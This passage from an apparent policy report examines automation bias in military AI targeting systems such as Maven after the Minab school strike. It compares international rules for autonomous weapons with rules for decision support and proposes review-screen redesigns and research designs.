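The Pentagon has most of the evidence needed to settle this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigative report in April, but the command had still not released it in July. Sources told Cohen that the military had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

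The delay may itself affect operators' judgement. While the strikes on Iran continued, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Staff who don't learn which of their approvals were wrong, or why, have no good way to adjust how much they trust a tool.

Maven's logs could show whether the software took the school from an existing list, how it ranked the site and what the reviewers saw. The target-development platform may have recorded who dismissed the alerts. The most useful comparison would be with other outdated entries from the same week. If reviewers removed far fewer outdated entries when Maven had recommended the site, with equally strong evidence and equal time to check, that would support automation bias. If they removed hardly any, whether or not Maven had recommended the site, the commanders' rush to supply targets would be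 the better explanation.

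## Why have autonomous weapons received more attention, and should they?

An officer apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. Yet for more than a decade, diplomats and campaigners worried about military AI have worked mainly towards rules for autonomous weapons. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that decision-support systems raise equally urgent problems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say policymakers have largely neglected the risks from these systems.

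These are expert judgements, and nobody seems to have published a count of the papers, meetings or laws devoted to each subject. People who study something also tend to think it deserves more attention. The imbalance depends on the field. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to a machine's advice, and the experiments with American and Australian cadets and Israeli personnel all tested advice given to a person. The imbalance is easier to check in diplomacy and law, where one can compare what the main rules cover.

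### What the existing rules cover

| Rule or process | Legal force | Autonomous weapons | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, since 2014 | None so far | Yes | No |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2012 | Binding within the Pentagon | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | Not binding | Mostly left to other talks | Yes |
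| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Binding on states that have joined | Yes | Disputed |

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, where they had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

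The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account that is sympathetic to a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States then weakened the text day by day. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By the end, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

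Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Twelve years of talks have not produced a treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to Maven's target lists.

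Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, has had more practical effect. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It may therefore require senior approval for a drone that chooses its own targets, but not for a program that chooses targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves nearly all of them.

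Officials can overstate what the directive requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official says a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. But the 2023 text does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise the necessary judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September 2026, which worried some Democrats in Congress. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous revision and led the aircraft identification experiment, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

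The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies to military AI in general, and it is the only one of the five texts that mentions automation bias. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". But the declaration is voluntary, and it sets no standard for the training, so a state could comply with a short course that does not affect trainees' decisions.

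The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI as a whole in December 2024, ten years after the first UN expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons. In Resolution 79/239, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than those weapons. Decision support is one of the main other areas, so the resolution partly corrects the imbalance in attention, but it sets no rules for how states use decision-support systems.

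Article 36, the oldest of these rules, obliges a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. A tool that changes how a force chooses whom to attack could be part of its method of warfare, but so could a map or a spreadsheet, which states do not review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory for decision-support systems.

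A legal review of a targeting tool would be harder than a review of a missile. Engineers can test whether a missile lands where its crew aimed it, but a targeting tool's results also depend on the staff who use it. The same software could be acceptable in a headquarters that spends half an hour on each target and dangerous in one that spends 20 seconds. The review would need to cover the procedure as well as the software, and the procedure can change after the review ends.

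### Why a weapon attracts attention more easily

A machine that hunts people is easy to imagine, and "killer robots" is an effective name for it. Maven, a decision-support system, is harder to see as a threat because it looks like office software, and Marines file routine situation reports in it. The vocabulary is also a barrier to public understanding. A speaker on PBS explained the difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems because many viewers were probably confused about it.

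Autonomous weapons also suit a treaty better than decision support does. States have banned or restricted particular weapons before, including blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Decision support is much harder to isolate. A shared map can help staff plan an attack, deliver food or avoid a hospital, and no state would agree to ban it. Negotiators would have to regulate how people use the map, which outsiders can rarely observe.

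People also tend to assume that a human decision is a safeguard. Task & Purpose quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. This distinction matters, but it can make decision support seem safe by definition. Just Security, by contrast, argues that many approaches to governing military AI assume human control is a meaningful safeguard, although operators may trust the system too much to provide one.

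Poor records add to the problem. Tech Policy Press reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Yet the military had publicly linked Maven to strikes there that February. If the military can't tell which strikes involved a tool, it will be hard for critics to find confirmed cases of harm or for supporters to show that the tool protected anyone.

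### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how autonomy can dominate a debate. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier set the terms. President Trump issued an order against the company on 27 February, and the next day the United States attacked Iran, using Claude to help identify targets.

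Neither exception ruled out that work, as long as people approved the strikes. Claude could help nominate a thousand targets, but Anthropic's terms did not let it select and attack one by itself. The public argument was largely about a weapon the Pentagon said it did not intend to build, and much less about how Claude was already being used. At least one Anthropic official did worry about Claude being used to compile target lists without validation.

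A company has good reasons to draw the line at autonomy. Both parties to a contract can understand a ban on fully autonomous weapons, whereas a clause requiring officers to think carefully about each target would be very hard to enforce. Anthropic could also reasonably object first to the use in which nobody could catch its model's mistakes. But a company that wanted to limit harm from decision support could have asked for something more concrete than careful thought, such as test results for target nomination or a record of how often officers rejected the model's suggestions.

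The debate in Congress has been similar. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the kill chain would make it easier to kill people and go to war. The Senate's draft defence bill would also address decision support by forbidding the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgement would involve. Its provisions on fully autonomous weapons are more specific. They would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

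### Which problem is more urgent?

Decision support deserves more immediate attention than autonomous weapons because forces already use it on a large scale. ABC17 News describes a video in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven was deployed across the entire department and replaced work that staff had done in eight or nine separate systems. The US Army told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and could reach 5,000 a day with more advanced tools. These figures come from a 404 Media report shared in Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*.

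At half an hour per target, three people on 12-hour shifts could review 55 targets a day. Reviewing 5,000 would take about 210 people. Unless the Army assigned that many or used the extra targets only as a pool to choose from, it would have to make each review much shorter.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a reviewer may lack time. The first is that the situation allows very little. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection would give leaders longer to decide. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so officers would have to check the software's answer, and the check could use up the time saved. If the software confirmed a launch three minutes sooner but officers needed five extra minutes to verify it, leaders would have two minutes less to decide. This argument depends on how much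 extra checking the software requires, since officers already have to verify warnings from conventional systems.

The second reason is that commanders create the shortage. An Israeli source quoted in *Warfare at AI Speed* said of the targeting staff, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Officers judged this way have little incentive to reject a nominated target. The chapter adds that they may be blamed if they override the software and the decision turns out badly, but can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation. Officers who formally have control may therefore not be free to disagree with the software.

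One reason to concentrate on autonomous weapons is that even a mediocre human check prevents some wrong attacks. Suppose software selects the wrong target ten times in 100. If officers catch half of the errors, five wrong attacks go ahead, whereas an autonomous weapon using the same software would carry out all ten. If the officers caught only one error, nine wrong attacks would go ahead, and the check would make little difference. The added danger of autonomy over decision support therefore depends heavily on how good the human review is.

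The total harm also depends on how often forces use each kind of system. In the example where officers catch half of the errors, autonomous weapons would cause more wrong attacks overall only if they selected more than half as many targets as the decision-support software did. This simplified comparison assumes that each mistake does equal harm and that both systems choose among similar targets, but some existing autonomous weapons only defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. The comparison is a reasonable argument for putting decision support first while that software accounts for most AI-assisted attacks, but that could change quickly. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

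Autonomous weapons can also repeat a mistake before anyone has time to stop them. Staff who wrongly approve one building as a target may discover the error before they attack the next, but a hundred drones with the same faulty software could all attack within a minute. Tech Policy Press warns that autonomous systems could cause accidental conflict, and mentions a recent US Navy test in which a "rogue drone" caused a tugboat to capsize. One accident isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen, but it shows that a machine can do physical damage without anyone choosing to attack.

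Some rules make sense only for autonomous weapons. States could limit how long such a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and what kinds of objects it may attack. They could also require a way to switch it off, or ban weapons that target people. None of these rules would help an officer decide whether a name on Lavender's list was correct. For that, the officer needs time, independent evidence and permission to refuse.

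Autonomous weapons deserve the attention they have received, but decision support lacks comparable rules and should have them. The work on autonomy has also been useful for decision support. Diplomats and campaigners developed the idea of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons, and Amoroso and colleagues extend it to systems that advise people.

### Is the boundary too blurred for separate rules?

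Some critics doubt that states can treat autonomous weapons and decision-support systems separately. Autonomous weapons are usually defined by their ability to select and engage targets, but "select" is ambiguous. If software picks one truck from 10,000 vehicles and an officer approves it after a glance, the officer has authorised the attack but has done little of the selecting. A commander might instead approve attacks on every missile launcher that a drone finds in one valley over the next six hours. That commander has decided what may be attacked in the valley, but has not chosen any particular launcher.

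Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Campaigners sometimes use the term broadly. After the Geneva conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", which could include much of what Maven does.

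The systems can also work together. Tech Policy Press describes how a partly invented intelligence assessment could lead to a target recommendation that an officer approves in seconds and a drone swarm carries out. Rules that covered only the drones would not address the false assessment, and people would still have little time to stop the attack if the rules covered only the assessment.

The two can still be told apart in practice by what happens if nobody acts. With a decision-support system, no attack happens until someone orders one, whereas an activated autonomous weapon attacks unless someone intervenes. The Patriot crews of 2003 could switch a single machine between these arrangements, and the difference was fatal for the pilot of the Navy F/A-18. A staff officer could apply this test to most equipment without settling what "select" means.

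The test doesn't measure how much an officer contributes, so one who approves everything within seconds passes it as easily as one who studies each file. States therefore need one set of rules about when a weapon may act without a further order, and another about the quality of the human decision, which would apply both to approving a target and to activating a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest something close to this for the United States. They would add guidelines on decision support to Directive 3000.09, including one that a named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target.

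A single international treaty would be more difficult. In Geneva, states argued until half past three in the morning about the word "negotiate", even though most of them wanted to regulate the weapons under discussion. Adding intelligence software, which many of them already use and keep secret, would give reluctant governments more to object to. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a multilateral treaty that covers decision support, but they accept national doctrine and military manuals as an alternative. The alternative seems more realistic for now, although a military can rewrite its own manual if it no longer wants to follow the rules.

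### What changed in 2026

The wars in Gaza and Iran have brought decision support into the political debate. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools. Witnesses included Steven Feldstein, who has criticised the pace of the strikes on Iran, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

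The hearing was more a sign of interest than a step towards legislation, because the commission investigates human rights and can't pass or amend bills. It also has much less influence over the Pentagon than the committees that write the annual defence bill. The subject has stayed on the agenda, though. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

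The United States and China have also begun to discuss human involvement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI.

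Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which could include a recommendation to strike one truck. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would not cover smaller attacks. Finally, he said that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. A president who ordered a campaign would meet that condition even if machines chose every target afterwards.

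Voice of America reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Each side could still cite it against the other as a public commitment, and the planned dialogue could make it more precise. So far, however, it calls only for a human to be involved, a standard met even by the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's nominations.

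The ICRC (2026) used broader language at the UN Security Council on 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference ended. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever weapons, technologies or methods a military uses. That wording can cover a ranked list of targets as well as a drone. To apply it to such a list, governments would have to decide how much time and evidence a reviewer needs, and be willing to attack fewer targets when reviewers don't have enough time or evidence.

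## What keeps operators' judgement sound?

An officer with enough time and evidence can still misjudge a target if the screen shows the machine's answer before the officer has looked at the evidence, or if the officer has never seen the tool fail. Researchers have tested remedies for both problems, though mostly with civilian participants. There is less evidence about procedures and staffing, which seem to have mattered more at Minab.

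### What the screen shows, and when

One simple change is to hide the machine's answer until the operator has given their own. An analyst who must first describe a blurred shape has to study it, instead of looking for reasons to agree with a label. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague.

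Answering before the AI does therefore reduces automation bias somewhat, but makes operators more attached to their own answers. It also helps little if they can't look at the evidence again. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiment answered before the robot did, and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed.

Users may not like the designs that protect their judgement. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An armed force that chooses software by asking soldiers what they prefer could easily pick a design that leaves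 them more likely to accept wrong advice.

Showing the machine's uncertainty should help operators decide which cases need a closer look. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed icing. Wing ice and tail ice call for different recoveries, so a wrong diagnosis was dangerous. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. The benefit depends on the confidence being realistic, and the US Air Force's experimental missile recogniser did not have realistic confidence.

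A confidence score also can't replace a date, because software may report 95 per cent confidence that a building matches its file even when the file is ten years old. Yet a date is easy to ignore, as the bypassed alerts before the Minab strike suggest. A warning is more likely to work if it appears on few entries, or if nobody can approve the target until someone has dealt with the warning.

The screen can also show the evidence against a target beside the evidence for it. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to be objective had no effect, but they became more even-handed when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. A targeting officer could similarly have to say what the building would look like if it were a clinic. This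 takes time even when the target is sound, and officers who are asked the same question every time soon answer it by rote.

Explanations are a popular remedy for over-reliance, but they can increase it, because a fluent reason can feel like evidence. In Kim and Vaughan's experiment with 308 participants, explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), reports an exception. In maze tasks with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

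This suggests that a useful explanation of a target would include evidence an officer can check, such as two dated images with a new wall outlined, which take a few seconds to compare. An explanation such as "matches the pattern of naval storage" gives the officer nothing to check.

### Learning where the tool fails

People seem to check a tool's advice more carefully after seeing it fail than after only hearing that it might. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make mistakes during training. Those who did later checked more of the evidence before following its advice. The experiment was too small to give a reliable estimate of how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent.

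Showing trainees an AI tool's failures can also make them distrust it. Many of the Australian cadets gave up on their AI labels after one mistake, so an instructor who shows a failure in every second case may teach trainees to ignore a good tool. It would be better to use the tool's real errors at about their real frequency, with extra practice on the most convincing ones.

Training may also reduce one kind of error but not another. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias. Those participants made fewer commission errors than the others, but just as many omission errors. This is worrying for Central Command, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice may be further evidence that training helps, although it could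 equally reflect who gets into West Point.

Regular practice without the tool is meant to prevent deskilling. The best current evidence that people lose such skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Something else could have caused the drop, and the study didn't test whether practice would restore the skill. Imagery analysts could practise by searching raw video by hand, though they would cover less of it. This would also show their commander how well they work without the tool.

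Operators need to know the tool's tested limits in some detail, including the sensors, terrain and weather it has worked with. The Army knew about Patriot's misclassifications before 2003, but the information didn't reach the crews. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending training on failures to commanders and to the technical staff who maintain the systems. This makes sense, because a commander who sets an impossible pace can undo an analyst's training.

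Secrecy can prevent staff from learning about failures. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the Pentagon and Central Command have increasingly used classification powers to restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share. There may also be too few people to train. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

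### A second reviewer, more time and the right to stop

Skitka's flight experiment also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong automated direction and to miss a problem the automation had not reported. Two people in front of one display can make the same mistake, so a second reviewer needs data the first has not used.

Such data probably existed for Minab. Defense One (2026) argues that targeting moved too fast for Central Command to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's records against those of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Connecting the records is slow and expensive. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office had already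 reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Reviewers can also answer different questions. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still alienate people whose help the campaign needs, so the policy adviser may have a reason to object when the legal adviser has none. But if both advisers mistake a school for a naval building, neither question will expose the error.

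A minimum review time would rule out approvals in 20 seconds. If each review had to last at least ten minutes, an officer could review at most 72 targets in a 12-hour shift, and 1,000 targets would need 14 officers. But an officer can let the time run out without paying attention. A cap on the number of targets per shift would probably be better, because the officer could settle an easy case in five minutes and spend half an hour on a doubtful one.

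Time is of little use to officers who can't say no. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the US military must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The law of war also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Officers therefore have a legal basis for stopping an attack, but a junior officer may not dare to use it.

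Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that people find it easier to refuse when others do. In the standard version, 65 per cent of participants gave another person what they believed was the maximum electric shock. When two actors posing as participants refused to continue, the figure fell to 10 per cent. A targeting staff is a very different setting, but a commander who openly accepts one officer's refusal may make others more likely to refuse. The drawback is that officers will sometimes stop a correct attack, which matters far more when the target is a missile launcher about to move than when it is a building.

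A right to stop could also apply to a whole campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Commanders would resist a general pause because it gives the enemy time to recover. They might accept a pause limited to targets with the same weakness, which after Minab would have meant fixed sites with old records.

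People also check more carefully when they expect to have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the wider research in 1999, concluded that people think more carefully when they must justify how they reached a decision than when they must answer only for its result. The result of an approval can depend on luck, so it is not a reliable sign of how carefully an officer checked.

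To make such accountability possible, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs and readable records of an AI system's reasoning. Logs create more work. They can also be used to blame the last person who pressed a button, so they should record who set the pace and what evidence the reviewer could see.

### Tests, limits and people who look for civilians

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

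A buyer needs to test the staff alone, the tool alone and the two together, on cases that include planted errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest simulated ranges that reproduce time pressure and the risk of escalation. They also want more testing before the standardised method that Congress has called for to assess the Pentagon's AI models is ready. Such tests take trained officers away from other work, and the results may go out of date when the supplier changes the software.

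The results could also determine where commanders may use a tool. Software that has passed tests only in desert could be set not to rank its detections in a city. This would prevent misplaced trust but deny operators help where they may need it most, so a commander in a hurry would want an exception. The limit should apply to the task as well as the terrain. A system's success at finding moving targets, the role Albergotti describes, is little evidence that it can assess an old file on a building.

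Civilian-harm staff map where civilians are, maintain the no-strike list, and may suggest a smaller or more precise weapon, according to Michigan Public (2026). Changing the weapon could save lives even when the target is correct.

The evidence that civilian-protection programmes reduce deaths is mostly expert judgement. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the Pentagon's programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians over the previous year. But the Pentagon cut the programme before there was much chance to measure its effect. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies. After its staff fell from 40 to nine,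 the centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

An assistant could help nine people read more reports, but it makes little sense to remove the records that would show whether its assessments were right. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. He added that militaries' AI tools lack features to prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

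### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command got some features like these after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven by the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

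Erfan quotes Palantir telling Bloomberg that the new function can find "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The company has published no results showing how often this happens, so the command's critics and supporters have to base their arguments mainly on how such a check would work.

The argument for using software to recheck targets is strong where a change is visible. People missed a new wall and a separate entrance at Minab, while software can compare old and new images of thousands of buildings without getting tired. Suppose ten sites on a list of 1,000 fixed targets are now civilian. Using recent images, the software flags eight of them and about 50 (5 per cent) of the other 990. At half an hour each, analysts could check the 58 flagged sites in 29 hours, while checking the whole list would take 500.

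The argument against using a second tool as a check is that it may share the first one's data and errors. If there are no fresh images for five of the ten civilian buildings, the second tool compares old data with old data and finds nothing wrong with those five. At the same success rate on the other five, it would flag only four of the ten. The six it missed would then look safer to attack because they had passed a check. Staff might also stop examining entries without a flag, or tire of flags that are wrong six times out of seven.

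Open-source data are a better safeguard than another model reading the military's own files, because they are independent of those files. A business listing that names a school doesn't depend on what the Defense Intelligence Agency believed in 2013. But many buildings have no listing, and an enemy could create a false one to protect a barracks. When a listing suggests that a target is civilian, operators should therefore investigate further rather than remove it automatically.

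Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst confirms that a flagged building is a school but nobody changes the original record, the building could reappear on the next target list. Some defence officials still worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike. The changes are worthwhile, and more AI is a reasonable part of them, but they will help most where they bring in new evidence and someone acts on it.

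### An approval screen for an old file

In a hypothetical case, an officer must decide whether to approve an attack on a building that a database lists as a naval storehouse. The entry dates from 2014 and the latest image of the building from 2019. The officer's current screen shows the label, a high priority, a recommended missile and an "Approve" button.

The redesigned screen opens with an unlabelled satellite image from the past week, and the officer writes down what the building appears to be. This might have helped at Minab, where, according to Erfan, an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. An officer who had not seen the label "naval facility" could well have identified the building as a school.

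The label then appears with the date when someone last confirmed the building's military use from new evidence. The date of the last edit would be misleading, because staff can review an entry several times without learning anything new. Beside the label, the screen groups all the information that comes from the same record, so the database entry, Maven's recommendation and the priority score count as one source.

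Another panel shows any evidence of civilian use, such as a map listing or a note from an analyst who used a different tool. If the panel is empty, the officer needs to know whether the software searched and found nothing or could not search. The harm estimate is dated and gives the number of civilians likely to be nearby at the planned hour.

Finally, the officer has to answer the question "Is this still actually a military target?" Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, raised it about Minab in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* The officer can approve the target only by attaching recent evidence. Otherwise the target goes to a second reviewer with another agency's data. A commander can override the lock, but only for one target at a time and with a name and a reason on record.

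| Change | Error it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recent image before the label | Anchoring on an old label | A new use that is not visible from above |
| Date of last new evidence | Mistaking a reviewed record for a current one | A recent observation that was wrong |
| Grouped sources | Counting one record several times | Separate sources with the same mistake |
| Evidence of civilian use | Overlooking a note or public listing | Use that nobody has recorded |
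| Dated harm estimate for the planned hour | Relying on old population figures | People who have just arrived |
| Lock and second reviewer | Approving a stale file to save time | A commander's deliberate override |

The lock is the most important change for a case like Minab, where commanders reportedly saw warnings and went ahead. It would have prevented them from dismissing all the warnings at once, though they could still have gone ahead.

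The redesign would slow a campaign down. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had old files and each took an extra half-hour, the extra work would take 150 hours. Thirteen people could finish it in about one 12-hour shift, or two people in just over six days. Commanders may have good reason to hit an air-defence site in the first hour, but a strike on a storehouse can usually wait until the next day because the building will still be there. Staff could do much of this work before a war, if someone checked again for recent changes shortly before the strike.

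## What should research examine, and how?

Only a trial with a working targeting staff could show whether the redesigned approval screen improves decisions. The tools already in use also need trials, and researchers could answer many of the open questions about them with existing methods.

| Question | Design | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do people decide better with the tool than without it? | Same staff in both conditions, on similar cases | Wrong approvals, missed targets, time |
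| Do they miss what the tool fails to flag? | Search of video in which the tool misses some launchers | Share of unflagged launchers found |
| Do they understand the situation and the tool's limits? | Questions during a frozen simulation | Correct answers |
| Does experience protect them from wrong advice? | Same task for cadets, sergeants, analysts and senior officers | Wrong advice followed, correct advice rejected |
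| Does a chain of command stop errors? | Full staffs with one planted error | Stage at which someone stops it |
| Does software that directs sensors distort the picture? | Simulated campaign with some randomly chosen flights | Gap between estimated and true activity |
| Do skills fade? | Staggered introduction over a year or more | Scores on tests without the tool |
| Do language models improve plans? | Teams with and without a model, graders unaware which is which | Plan quality, planted errors left in |

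### The same staff with and without the tool

Most results mean little unless researchers also test the same staff without the tool. An officer who follows 8 per cent of a tool's wrong recommendations may still make fewer mistakes than without it. But a tool can also fail to improve performance. The National Academies cite Kibbe and McDowell, who found in 1995 that image analysts using a target-recognition system rarely did better than the analysts or the system alone.

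Researchers could give half the staff one set of old cases with the tool and then a similar set without it, while the other half worked in the reverse order. This would keep practice and tiredness from favouring either condition. They would need cases where later evidence had settled what each target was, which may make the cases easier than average, since ambiguous ones often stay unresolved. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) recommend a similar comparison between a new military system and the one it replaces in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*.

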